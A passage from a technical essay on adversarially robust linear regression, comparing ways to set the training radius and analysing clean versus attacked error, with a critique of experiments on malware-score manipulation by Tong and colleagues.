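Their radius is again a constant divided by $\sqrt n$, but each of their features has variance $1/d$. An $\ell_2$ radius of $c/\sqrt n$ is therefore $c\sqrt{d/n}$ when measured in standard deviations of a feature, and this doesn't shrink while $d/n$ stays fixed. A defender who adds features as quickly as files shouldn't expect the radius to fall in these units.

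Under the feature scaling that Aolaritei and colleagues use, the quantity they minimise equals the clean error minus the noise variance. Their method therefore finds the radius with the lowest clean error.

### Cross-validation

In cross-validation, the defender searches for the same radius by trial and error. In the five-fold version, the defender splits the data into five parts, fits the model on four of them at each candidate radius, and measures the error on the fifth. After each part has served once as the test set, the defender picks the radius with the lowest average error.

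Choosing the radius that minimizes expected clean error is a sensible way to prevent overfitting on clean data, but it ignores protection against an attacker. In the toy example with 100 files, the ridge weight with the lowest expected clean error is 0.005, which corresponds to an $\ell_2$ radius of about 0.013. With 10,000 files, the radius is about 0.00013. It shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the noise-rule radius or the profile radius. Even at 100 files it is only about a ninth of the exact profile radius of 0.11, so the rules that ignore the attacker also give different radii from one another.

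The defender can also cross-validate on simulated attacks. The procedure is the same, except that the defender measures the worst-case error on each held-out file at the attacker's radius $\varepsilon$. This method still needs an assumption about the attacker, and it chooses only the training radius $\hat\varepsilon$ that works best against that attacker with the available data.

With unlimited data, the best training radius is the attacker's radius, because the robust objective then equals the adversarial error. The two can differ when data is limited, because the training radius also has to control overfitting. In experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, the training radius with the lowest error under attack wasn't always the radius of the attack.

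A defender with estimates of $\lambda$ and $z$ can simulate attacks without assuming the worst case, by calculating the paying attacker's best response on each held-out file and leaving a share $1-q$ of the files clean. The defender should recalculate the attacks for every candidate model, because files that attackers tailored to last year's coefficients will make a model with different coefficients look safer than it is.

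### Noise radii beside an attacker's radius

The table compares the two rules with an attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 standard deviations, assuming 135 standardised, independent features, $\ell_\infty$ changes and a failure probability of 5%. The first column of radii uses the bound proved by Stefansson and colleagues, which includes a small-sample correction. The second uses the 95th percentile of the noise rule's threshold itself.

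| Number of files $n$ | Noise rule, proven bound | Noise rule, direct calculation | Profile inference | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.66 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.110 | 0.089 | 0.059 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.0089 | 0.0059 | 0.2 |

(The profile radius for 100 files stretches a large-sample formula, so it is only a rough guide.)

The proven bound drops below the attacker's radius at about 3,200 files. For the 18,658 PDF files of Tong and colleagues, the bound would be 0.08. If the coefficients were $(0.6, 0.8)$ and zero for all the other features, a defender using the bound at a million files would prepare for pushes of 0.015 points, while the attacker could push the score by 0.28. A company that keeps following the noise rule will therefore have less protection as it collects more data, even though its estimates of the coefficients improve.

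With little data, the radius is too large instead. When the features are standardised and the scores are roughly normal, a radius of 1.25 is enough to make every coefficient zero, however good the features are. The proven bound at 100 files is 1.66, so a defender who used it would discard the whole model just to guard against noise.

A noise-based radius can serve as a minimum. If the attacker is weak and the data are scarce, a radius based only on the attacker may leave the model fitting noise, so it makes sense to raise it to the noise radius. The defender should use the larger of the two radii, not their sum, because an attacker-based radius above the minimum already satisfies the noise rule.

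The radii must use the same norm, units and shape of limit, and the noise radius must be well below the radius at which the coefficients become zero. If the noise radius is too large, the defender can simulate the noise with a smaller factor, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, or use the cross-validated radius as the minimum.

The larger radius weakens the statistical guarantee. In the earlier example, only two of the 135 features matter, with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8, and the noise variance is 0.25. At the proven noise radius, the bound on the squared difference from the true model's predictions is 0.42 for 10,000 files and 0.04 for a million. At the attacker's radius of 0.2, the bound stays at 0.83 however many files the defender collects, not far below the 1.0 from ignoring every feature. The actual difference may be much smaller, but it doesn't go to zero, because a fixed radius keeps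 shrinking the coefficients after the noise has averaged out.

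## What a larger radius costs on unattacked data

As data accumulate, the defender has less reason to shrink the coefficients to counter noise. With unlimited data, shrinkage serves only to protect against attackers, and it increases the error on unattacked data. When the features are independent and normally distributed, we can calculate this increase exactly.

### Two error formulas

Let every feature have a standard deviation of 1, and let the true values follow coefficients $\theta_0$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Javanmard and colleagues show that a model with coefficients $\theta$ then has clean error

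$$S = \sigma^2 + \|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

and, under $\ell_2$ changes of radius $\varepsilon$, adversarial error

$$A = S + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\|\theta\|\sqrt S .$$

Norms without a subscript are $\ell_2$ norms. The second formula averages the worst-case squared error, $(|y-\hat y|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|)^2$. For the average absolute residual, it uses $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt S$, or about $0.8\sqrt S$.

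Among all coefficient vectors of a given length, the one closest to $\theta_0$ is a multiple of $\theta_0$. The best robust model is therefore $t\theta_0$ for some $t$ between 0 and 1, and we only need to find $t$.

### A worked case

If $\sigma = \|\theta_0\| = 1$, the features explain half the variance of $y$. Ordinary least squares with unlimited data finds $\theta_0$ and has a clean error of 1.

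| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Share of $\theta_0$ kept | Clean error, robust model | Adversarial error, ordinary model | Adversarial error, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 1.01 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 1.05 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 1.23 | 2.05 | 1.76 |
| 0.7 | 26% | 1.54 | 2.61 | 1.94 |
| 0.886 or more | 0% | 2.00 | 3.20 at 0.886 | 2.00 |

A small radius adds little error on unattacked data, but it also gives very little protection. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attack adds 0.17 to the ordinary model's error, and robust fitting removes less than 0.01 of that increase. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the attack doubles the ordinary model's error, and the robust model's error under attack is still 76% higher than the ordinary model's error without an attack.

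A radius of 0.5 can be small relative to the input. Javanmard and colleagues plot this same case with 1,000 features, where a typical input has a length of about 32, so the attacker moves it by less than 2% of its length. The change does so much damage because the attacker aligns it with the coefficients. A change of the same length in a random direction would typically move the prediction by about 0.016 instead of 0.5. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers the same regression with a weaker requirement, that the model withstand all but a small share of the possible changes. However small that share is, the gap to ordinary performance vanishes as the number of features grows, while the gap for worst-case changes remains. A defender worried about drifting sensors rather than an adversary therefore has little reason to accept the extra error that a worst-case radius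 causes on unattacked data.

The small-step argument behind the ceiling $\|X^\top y\|/\|y\|_1$ for a finite data set also gives the radius at which the zero model becomes best here. Moving from zero to $t\theta_0$ lowers clean error by about $2t\|\theta_0\|^2$. The attacker's push adds about $2\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon\, t\|\theta_0\|\sqrt{\sigma^2+\|\theta_0\|^2}$, because the zero model's clean error is the whole variance of $y$. The two are equal at

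$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{\|\theta_0\|^2}{\sigma^2+\|\theta_0\|^2}} .$$

The fraction under the second root is the share of variance that the features explain. With a share of one half, the threshold is $1.253\times0.707 = 0.886$. With a share of 10%, it is 0.40, and a defender should give up the model at that radius. Weaker models have lower thresholds, but giving them up also loses less predictive power.

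### How many inputs must be attacked

Robust fitting lowers the average error only if it saves more on attacked inputs than it loses on clean ones. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it saves 0.29 on each attacked input and loses 0.23 on each clean one. The attack share $q$ at which these balance is

$$q = \frac{0.23}{0.23+0.29} \approx 0.45 .$$

If attackers change fewer than about 45% of the inputs, the defender does better with ordinary least squares than with the robust model.

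The break-even share hardly depends on the radius here. It is 48% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and stays near 45% from 0.5 up to 0.886. It starts near one half because, at a small radius, the loss on a clean input nearly equals the gain on an attacked one. If the defender removes a small share $u$ of the coefficients, clean error rises by $u^2$ and the attacker's extra damage falls by about $1.6\,\varepsilon u$. Adversarial error includes both effects, so it falls by about $1.6\,\varepsilon u - u^2$, which is largest at $u = 0.8\,\varepsilon$. The loss and the gain are then both about $0.64\,\varepsilon^2$.

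That is a high bar for something like malware scanning, where most files may well be clean. But the defender doesn't have to choose between no protection and full protection. Javanmard and colleagues also minimize a weighted sum of the two errors, and a weight of $(1-q)/q$ on clean error gives the best model for attack share $q$. They prove that, with enough data per feature, robust regression with some training radius reaches each of these compromises. For an attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the results are:

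| Attack share $q$ | Share of $\theta_0$ kept | Training radius with the same result | Average error, ordinary | Average error, robust at 0.5 | Average error, compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 0.07 | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 86% | 0.17 | 1.26 | 1.36 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 74% | 0.29 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| 100% | 52% | 0.50 | 2.05 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

When the attack share is low, the best training radius is well below the attacker's. At a 10% share, even the best compromise improves on ordinary least squares by less than half a percent, so a defender could reasonably skip robust training. Using the attacker's full radius would raise the average error by 16%.

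In *Robust Linear Regression*, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) reach one of these compromises by minimizing clean error plus $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2$. They prove that the resulting fit has the lowest possible adversarial error up to a constant factor, for any norm and for correlated features. In the worked case, the fit keeps $1/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ of the coefficients. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ that is 80%, which gives a clean error of 1.04 and an adversarial error of 1.85. This is about two thirds of the reduction in adversarial error that full robust fitting achieves, with a sixth of the increase in clean error. It lowers average error once the attack share reaches 17%.

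The guarantee is weak at this scale. For normally distributed data, the constant can be as large as 1.8, whereas the ordinary model's adversarial error here is only 1.16 times the optimum. Such constants don't matter when studying how errors grow with thousands of features, but a defender can't use them to choose between two reasonable models.

The argument for the 80% model is stronger when the attacker, like a malware author, pushes every prediction the same way. The residuals then cancel out of the middle term, and the attacked error is $S + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2$, exactly what Dohmatob and Scetbon minimize. This assumes the defender doesn't offset the push by adding a constant to every score. The attacked error is then 1.20 for the 80% model, 1.25 for the ordinary model and 1.30 for the one that keeps 52%, so full robust fitting would do worse than ordinary least squares even if attackers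 changed every input.

### With limited data

With few data points per feature, a positive radius can lower clean error, because shrinking the coefficients also reduces overfitting. Javanmard and colleagues calculated this reduction in error for large numbers of data points $n$ and features $d$, with $n/d$ fixed. Their calculations closely matched simulations averaged over 100 random data sets.

The table below gives the limiting clean errors for the worked case. Its last column shows the lowest clean error a ridge penalty can reach.

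| Data points per feature | Ordinary | Robust, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | Robust, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.01 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.00 |

With two data points per feature, a radius of 0.5 cuts clean error by almost 30% and adversarial error from 4.10 to 2.31, so there is no trade-off between them. With ten data points per feature, a very small radius still helps a little, but Javanmard and colleagues report that the radius becomes harmful at about 0.15. With a hundred, there is almost no overfitting to prevent.

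They also derive how clean error responds to the first bit of radius. Writing $m$ for $n/d$, which must be above 1, clean error in the worked case is approximately

$$\frac{m}{m-1} - 1.6\,\frac{m}{(m-1)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

for small $\varepsilon$. The slope is $-3.2$ at $m=2$, $-0.20$ at 10 and $-0.016$ at 100. So the first bit of radius always helps in theory, but for a defender with plenty of data the help is too small to notice.

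The sensible baseline for the robust model is a well-tuned ridge model, because a defender with as little data as $m=2$ would normally use a penalty anyway. The best ridge penalty does slightly better there on clean data than either radius, so the gain at $m=2$ isn't due to robustness as such. Compared with ridge, a radius of 0.5 does worse by about 0.01 at two data points per feature, 0.15 at ten and 0.22 at a hundred. The loss is small with scarce data because the defender would have shrunk the coefficients in any case.

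When there are more features than data points, clean error again falls as the radius grows from small to moderate values. The drop is steepest near $n = d$, where ordinary least squares fits the noise exactly with enormous coefficients and its clean error has no upper limit. At small radii, clean error still peaks near $n = d$ as features are added. Larger radii move the peak towards models with more features, so a defender who adds features to a robust model cannot assume that the peak is still at $n = d$.

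Tong and colleagues' PDF data have 138 files per feature. At that ratio, if the features were normally distributed and the linear model were correct, overfitting would add less than 1% to the clean error of ordinary least squares. Reducing overfitting would therefore offset little of the clean error that a larger radius adds.

### When robustness is free

In the worked case, every positive radius calls for some shrinkage. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in an earlier paper also called *Robust Linear Regression*, find a range of radii over which it doesn't. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, the true coefficients remain the best robust model under $\ell_2$ changes up to

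$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\|\theta_0\|}{\sqrt{\theta_0^\top\Sigma^{-1}\theta_0}} ,$$

which is 0.80 for independent features with standard deviation 1.

The two results differ because Scetbon and Dohmatob measure the attacked prediction against the noise-free value $x^\top\theta_0$ instead of $y$. At $\theta = \theta_0$, the prediction therefore has no error before the attack. Moving away from $\theta_0$ creates an error, which the attacker's push multiplies. This gives the adversarial error a kink at $\theta_0$, so the best model stays there when the radius is small. Noise removes the kink because there is then always some error for the attacker to exploit.

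Which version applies depends on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) explains that measuring error against the true function assumes the attacker can't see the future value of $y$, while measuring it against $y$ assumes the attacker can. In the worked case with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an attacker who knows $x^\top\theta_0$ but not the noise can raise the ordinary model's squared error only to 1.25. The model that keeps 52% would have an error of 1.50 under the same kind of attack.

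It isn't obvious which assumption suits malware. The "noise" in a file's score is everything the features fail to capture, and the file's author knows a good deal about that. But an author who only wants a low score has no use for that knowledge.

A model that loses little accuracy on clean data is also not necessarily safe from attack. Suppose the noise is small, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\|\theta_0\| = 1$, and the attacker can see $y$. Clean error is 0.01, and an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ raises it to 0.34. The best robust model shrinks the coefficients to 93% of their size and lowers the attacked error only to 0.32. The defender gives up little clean accuracy in absolute terms because little protection is available.

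Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, shows that for independent features and $\ell_2$ changes, no linear model can keep its errors on attacked and unattacked data both close to the noise variance once $\varepsilon$ is well above $\sigma/\|\theta_0\|$, unless the features explain little to begin with. This ratio is 0.1 in the low-noise example and 0.5 for the toy PDF model, which has noise variance 0.25 and coefficients $(0.6, 0.8)$. The ratio is smaller when the undefended model is more accurate, so a smaller attack is enough to ruin that accuracy.

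### The norm and correlated features

Under $\ell_\infty$ changes, how much a given radius increases clean error depends on how many features the model needs. Suppose $\theta_0$ has length 1 and spreads its weight evenly over $d$ independent features. The dual norm of the coefficients is then $\sqrt d$, so an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $\varepsilon$ has the same effect as an $\ell_2$ radius of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. With 100 features, protecting against changes of 0.05 standard deviations per feature increases clean error by 23%, as the radius of 0.5 does in the worked case. At a radius of 0.089, the defender should discard the model. If the whole signal is in one feature, that threshold is again 0.886.

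Bahmani states that robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes can't be guaranteed beyond a radius of order $1/\sqrt d$, which is right for evenly spread coefficients but not for all models. The formula contains the largest possible value of $\|\theta\|_2^2/\|\theta\|_1^2$, which Bahmani gives as $1/d$, but $1/d is the smallest value. The largest is 1, for a model with a single feature. A defender whose model relies on a few strong features can therefore use a much larger $\ell_\infty$ radius than the stated limit suggests.

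Ribeiro and Schön found a related result when they fitted models with more features than data points. In one of their simulations, adding features kept lowering both clean error and adversarial error under $\ell_2$ changes but kept raising adversarial error under $\ell_\infty$ changes. A defender who measured only clean error would have missed that increase.

The increase in clean error also depends on whether the easily attacked features are the informative ones. In an example from Scetbon and Dohmatob, two independent features have true coefficients $(0.1, 1)$ for one choice of the example's parameter. A radius of 1 lets the attacker move the first feature by 10, the second by 0.1, or some combination of both. If the model uses the true coefficients, the attacker can shift its prediction by up to 1.005. Dropping the first feature reduces this maximum shift to 0.1 and raises clean error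 by only 0.01. Shrinking both coefficients by the same percentage to get the same reduction would raise clean error by 0.82.

They prove that the disadvantage of uniform shrinkage can be arbitrarily large in examples of this kind. Even in this example, a defender who doesn't scale the features by effort adds about eighty times as much error on unattacked data for the same protection.

Correlation matters in a similar way. The table uses the toy PDF model, but with a correlation of 0.9 between script code and embedded objects. The noise variance is still 0.25. The table also includes a case where one coefficient is negative.

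| Features | True coefficients | Free up to (attacker can't see $y$) | Zero model best from (attacker sees $y$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.9 | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.94 | 1.62 |
| Independent | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Correlation 0.9 | $(0.6, -0.8)$ | 0.25 | 0.58 |

In the first row, the model relies on what the two features have in common, which varies a lot between files, so a change of fixed size is small by comparison. In the last row, it relies mostly on the difference between two nearly identical features, which is naturally small and easy for an attacker to fake.

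Scetbon and Dohmatob point out that under $\ell_2$ changes, the best robust model is a ridge solution even when the features are correlated. Ridge regression shrinks the combinations of features with the least variance most, so the model loses these combinations first as the radius grows. How much this raises the error on unattacked data depends on how much of the signal they carried.

### Beyond linear models

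Part of the trade-off holds for any prediction rule. If an attacker can move a prediction by $g$, the predictions before and after the attack can't both be close to the true value. At least one of them is off by $g/2$ or more, and their squared errors add up to at least $g^2/2$. Bahmani proves a bound of this type for regression and classification, with a slightly smaller constant. In the notation used here, it is

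$$S + A \;\ge\; \tfrac13\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[g^2\bigr] ,$$

where $g$ is the largest movement possible within the radius. For a linear model $g$ is always $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$.

The bound is far too loose for setting a radius. For the ordinary model in the worked case at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it requires the two errors to sum to at least 0.08, but they sum to 3.05. It is useful for explaining why accuracy and robustness conflict. If every accurate model changes steeply with its inputs, no training method can make one robust without losing accuracy.

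Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study models flexible enough to follow any smooth curve. When the true function has a bounded slope, the best achievable adversarial error, measured against that function, is of order

$$\varepsilon^2 + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} ,$$

where $\beta$, here at least 1, describes how smooth the function is. More data shrink the second term but not the first. A linear model behaves the same way, since $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2$ remains after the estimation error has gone.

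The main result concerns models that fit the training data exactly. Their error on unattacked data can shrink at the best possible rate, because they can follow the true function almost everywhere and jump to the noisy training values only at the data points. But an attacker can move an input onto a nearby training point, so that the prediction includes that point's noise. With ten training points within reach, the largest noise is typically 1.8 standard deviations, and with a thousand it is 3.4. More data therefore make the model less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. Models that fit the data only loosely avoid this, and their adversarial error can shrink at the best possible rate.

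If the defender's model class is flexible, a model that fits the training data exactly may do as well on clean data as a smoother one. Clean error then gives the defender no reason to choose the smoother model, even though it is much safer under attack.

Measurements on neural networks give a rough idea of how much a larger radius affects performance on unattacked data. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The radius is the most that any pixel value can change (an $\ell_\infty$ limit), measured in units of 1/255 of the full range.

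| Training radius | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.9% | 66.9% |
| 8 | 79.9% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| 16 | 67.7% | 27.1% |

Raising the training radius from 4 to 16 lowers accuracy on clean images by 20 percentage points. The attacked accuracies don't measure any gain in robustness from the larger radius, because the attacks grow with it.

Another of their experiments is closer to the choice a defender makes. They kept the radius at 8 and varied the largest step that the simulated attacks could take during training. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 times the radius lowered clean accuracy by 4.1 points and raised accuracy under attack by 3.0. Raising it again to 2.5 times lowered clean accuracy by another 4.0 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 0.7. By the same break-even calculation, the first increase improves average accuracy only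 if attackers change more than 58% of the images, and the second only if they change more than 86%.

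## When the real attacker is weaker or stronger than assumed

Defenders rarely know the attacker's radius $\varepsilon$, so they fit the model with an assumed radius $\hat\varepsilon$. In the worked Gaussian case ($\sigma = \|\theta_0\| = 1$, unlimited data, $\ell_2$ changes), the formula for adversarial error gives the result for any pair of the two:

| Real radius $\varepsilon$ | $\hat\varepsilon = 0$ | $\hat\varepsilon = 0.25$ | $\hat\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\hat\varepsilon \ge 0.886$ |
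|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.05 | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 2.93 | 2.42 | 2.00 |

Overestimating the attacker can't push the error above 2.00, the error of a model that ignores its inputs. An assumed radius above the real one shrinks the coefficients past their best value. Because adversarial error is convex in the coefficients, it then rises steadily towards 2.00 as the coefficients approach zero.

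The harm from underestimating the attacker has no such limit. If the real radius is 2, the ordinary model has an error of 8.19 and the model fitted with $\hat\varepsilon = 0.5$ has an error of 4.14. Both errors keep growing as the attacker gets stronger.

For moderate mistakes, the table shows that underestimating the attacker's radius does slightly less harm than overestimating it by the same amount. When the real radius is 0.25, assuming 0 gives 1.46 and assuming 0.5 gives 1.48. When it is 0.5, assuming 0.25 gives 1.84 and assuming 0.75 gives 1.86. These results don't support assuming a strong attacker whenever the defender is in doubt. When the real radius is 1, however, the zero model is the best one, so overestimating does no harm.

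Slightly overestimating or underestimating the attacker's strength has little effect on the error. If the real radius is 0.5, assuming 0.4 or 0.6 raises the error by less than 1%, because the error curve is flat near its minimum.

Greatly underestimating the attacker amounts to using no defense, while greatly overestimating it leads to the zero model, which ignores the inputs. The undefended model has lower error than the zero model when the real radius is below about 0.48, and higher error above that. This break-even radius is 0.20 if the features explain 10% of the variance and 0.77 if they explain 90%.

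The unlimited loss also depends on the table's assumption that the attacker uses the whole budget to make the error as large as possible. If the attacker instead wants the prediction to reach a target $z$, the squared error levels off at $(z-y)^2$, where $y$ is the true value. For a target two standard deviations from the true value, that limit is four times the zero model's error, so underestimating such an attacker can still be much worse than overestimating one.

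### Experiments with misjudged attackers

Tong and colleagues tested their equilibrium model, the one with the penalty $c\|\theta\|^4$, on three data sets. There were five defenders in each case.

| | Wine quality | Boston housing | PDF malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data points | 1,599 | 506 | 6,000 |
| Features | 11 | 13 | 10 |
| Mean true value | 5.64 | 22.53 | 5.56 |
| Standard deviation | 0.81 | 9.20 | 2.66 |
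| Attacker's target | 5 standard deviations higher, at most 10 | 2 standard deviations higher | 2 standard deviations lower, malicious files only |
| Assumed $\lambda$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Assumed $q$ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

(The housing values are median home prices in thousands of dollars. The ten PDF features are principal components, weighted combinations of the original 135 features that capture as much of their variation as possible.)

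They split the data at random into training and test halves, fitted the models on the training half, and calculated the attacker's best response on the test half. The attacks changed numbers in a table and did not require building a PDF file with the altered features. The score was the root of the expected squared error, with attacked inputs weighted by $q$ and clean ones by $1-q$. They compared the equilibrium model with least squares, lasso and ridge regression.

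In one set of experiments, the defenders knew $\lambda$, $q$ and the targets exactly. The equilibrium model did clearly better than the alternatives on the wine data, and the housing results also suggested an advantage. On the PDF files, it did worse than the lasso at $q = 0$, when there were no attacks.

In the other, more relevant set, the defenders kept the assumed values in the table while the real $\lambda$ and $q$ varied over a grid. Each cell is an average over 50 runs. The defenders also guessed the target wrong, either too close or too far away. On the wine data, the equilibrium model beat all three alternatives throughout the grid. On the housing data, it did at least as well as the others except at $q = 0$.

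Tong and colleagues conclude that the results support their advice to overestimate the attacker. The experiments are weaker evidence for it than they look.

### The ridge baseline is the same method with a smaller penalty

Tong and colleagues chose the lasso and ridge penalties by cross-validation, which does not account for the attacker, but based the equilibrium model's penalty on the attacker's strength.

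For ridge regression, this difference in penalty is the *only* difference. The slope of $c\|\theta\|^4$ is $4c\|\theta\|^2\theta$, and the slope of a ridge penalty $M\|\theta\|^2$ is $2M\theta$. They are equal when

$$M = 2c\,\|\theta\|^2 .$$

Both problems are convex, so the equilibrium coefficients are exactly the ridge coefficients for that weight on any data set, provided both methods treat the intercept and feature scaling the same way. The comparison with ridge is therefore between two weights for the same method.

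The equilibrium ridge weight can be much larger than the one that minimizes expected clean error. In the toy PDF model with five defenders, $\lambda = 1$, $q = 0.4$ and targets 4 points away, the equilibrium model shrinks the coefficients to 27% of their true values, which corresponds to a ridge weight of about 2.7 per file. The weight that minimizes expected clean error is 0.005 for 100 files, more than 500 times smaller, and it falls further with more data.

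The experiments show that a penalty tuned on clean data gives too little protection against a strong attacker, but not that the equilibrium formula finds a better penalty than a simpler rule would. Testing that would require choosing the ridge baseline's weight on simulated attacks, using the same beliefs about $\lambda$, $q$ and $z$.

### Lower errors against weaker attackers

The argument for overestimating the attacker's strength rests mainly on the PDF grid. Tong and colleagues mark the region where the real attacker is weaker than assumed and point out that errors are lower there than elsewhere in the grid. They see a similar pattern for wine.

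The assumptions are the same in every cell, so the fitted model is too, apart from random variation. Errors are lower in the marked region because the attackers there are weaker. The Gaussian table has the same pattern in its first column, where the defender assumes no attacker, with an error of 1.00 against no attack and 3.60 against a radius of 1. The lower error against no attack is not a reason to assume $\hat\varepsilon = 0$.

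Testing the advice requires holding the real attacker fixed and varying the assumption, which means reading the Gaussian table along a row. The appendix makes such a test possible with wine grids for assumed $\lambda$ of 0.5 and 1.5, which use the same assumed attack share and range of exaggerated targets. Tong and colleagues don't compare the two grids cell by cell, and say only that other assumed values gave consistent results.

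The grid also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. For a given model, $\lambda$ and target, the expected squared error is linear in $q$, so the errors at $q = 0$ and $q = 1$ determine every cell in between.

### When lasso and ridge did worse than least squares

On the housing data, lasso and ridge had larger errors than least squares at high attack shares. Tong and colleagues call this surprising, since both methods are equivalent to robust regression for some uncertainty set. They attribute the result to a penalty that was too small for the attacks, and say that regularized models can degrade quickly in that case.

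In other words, too little protection turned out worse than none. It's hard to see why that would happen with ridge regression. Any ridge penalty makes the coefficient vector shorter than the least-squares vector on the same features, and a shorter vector lowers $w$, the fraction of the way to the target that the attacker moves each prediction.

Suppose the model's errors average zero and every target is a distance $D$ above the true value. With clean error $S$, the attacked error is then

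$$(1-w)^2 S + w^2 D^2 ,$$

which increases with $w$ once $w$ exceeds $S/(S+D^2)$. With $D$ at two standard deviations, this threshold is at most 0.2 for any model that is no worse than predicting the average. Against all but weak attacks, then, a slightly too small ridge penalty should help slightly. Something else probably caused the ridge result, perhaps a difference in how the methods scaled the features or handled the intercept.

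The lasso result is easier to explain. When two features are nearly identical, the lasso may drop one and put all the weight on the other. Coefficients of $(0.5, 0.5)$ have an $\ell_2$ length of 0.71, whereas $(1, 0)$ has a length of 1. The predictions barely change, but an attacker penalized for squared changes can now shift them by the same amount with smaller changes to the features. The lasso protects against changes bounded in $\ell_\infty$ norm, and this attacker's changes aren't bounded that way.

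### Overestimated and underestimated targets

The assumed targets are also a problem. The preprint uses the same constant for every wine, chosen at random between 4.05 (five standard deviations) and 10 in the "overestimated" case and between 0 and 4.05 in the "underestimated" case. The average wine scores 5.64, so an "underestimated" target of 2 is further from most wines' true scores than an "overestimated" target of 7.

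What enters the penalty is $\|z-y\|^2$, the squared distance between targets and true values. For a constant target, its average per wine is the average squared distance of the constant from 5.64, plus the variance of the scores. The published version of the paper by Tong and colleagues instead adds the random number to each true score, which gives very different values:

| Assumed target | Average $(z-y)^2$, constant target | Average $(z-y)^2$, offset from the true value |
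|---|---|---|
| Wine, "underestimated" | 15.1 | 5.5 |
| Wine, "overestimated" | 5.5 | 52.3 |
| Housing, "overestimated" | 92 | 536 |

The real attacker's value is about 16 for wine and 339 for housing. With constant targets, the wine labels are therefore reversed, and the housing target labelled "overestimated" is a large underestimate. That target is between 18.4 and 27.6, close to the average house price.

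With offsets, all the labels are correct, so the constant may just be a misprint. But both versions describe the wine and PDF results in nearly the same words, so it is unclear which formula the code used. The published version moves the housing results to a supplement.

The mix-up may affect the fitted models less than the labels. Going from 5.5 to 52.3 multiplies $c$ by 9.5, but when the penalty is large, this only roughly halves the coefficients. This weak dependence also helps explain why the equilibrium model did well under such different assumptions.

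### A direct test of overestimating

The experiments don't include this comparison, but we can make it with the toy PDF model. Let the real attacker have $\lambda = 1$ and $q = 0.4$, with every target 4 points above the true score. Each defender uses the formula for $c$ with one of three beliefs about the attacker's strength: the correct one, an underestimate ($\lambda = 2$, $q = 0.2$), or an overestimate ($\lambda = 0.5$, $q = 0.8$). We calculate the errors below using the attacker's exact best response, not the approximation that the formula relies on.

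| | Underestimate | Correct | Overestimate | Best possible common model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One defender | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Five defenders, $c$ as published | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Five defenders, $c$ multiplied by five | 1.23 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.95 |

With one defender, overestimating the attacker's strength gives worse results than underestimating it or assuming the correct value, but with five defenders it gives better results than even the correct value. The published formula's penalty is too small for several similar models under weak attacks, and overestimating the attacker's strength happens to compensate for this.

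Multiplying $c$ by five, the correction derived earlier, works better. A correct belief about the attacker's strength then gives almost the lowest possible error, and overestimating the strength raises the error again. With five defenders, underestimating still raises the error more than overestimating does, because the attacker gains from all five models at once.

Tong and colleagues also used five defenders, so their advice may have been right for their own experiments, though not for the reason they give. It isn't a good default for a single defender. The calculation is for independent features and unlimited data, and a different attacker could change the order of the columns.

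### The best training radius with limited data

Even a defender who knows the attacker's radius exactly may do better by training with a different one. With limited data, the radius also controls overfitting, as discussed earlier. In the worked Gaussian case, the large-sample theory of Javanmard and colleagues makes it possible to calculate the best training radius against a real radius of 0.5:

| Data points per feature | Best training radius | Adversarial error at that radius | Adversarial error when training at 0.5 |
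|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.97 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

With two data points per feature, the best training radius is about twice the attacker's, and using it reduces the error by 15%. That gain is less impressive than it sounds, because ignoring the features gives an error of 2.00. With ten data points per feature, the best radius is a fifth larger than the attacker's, but using it reduces the error by less than 1%.

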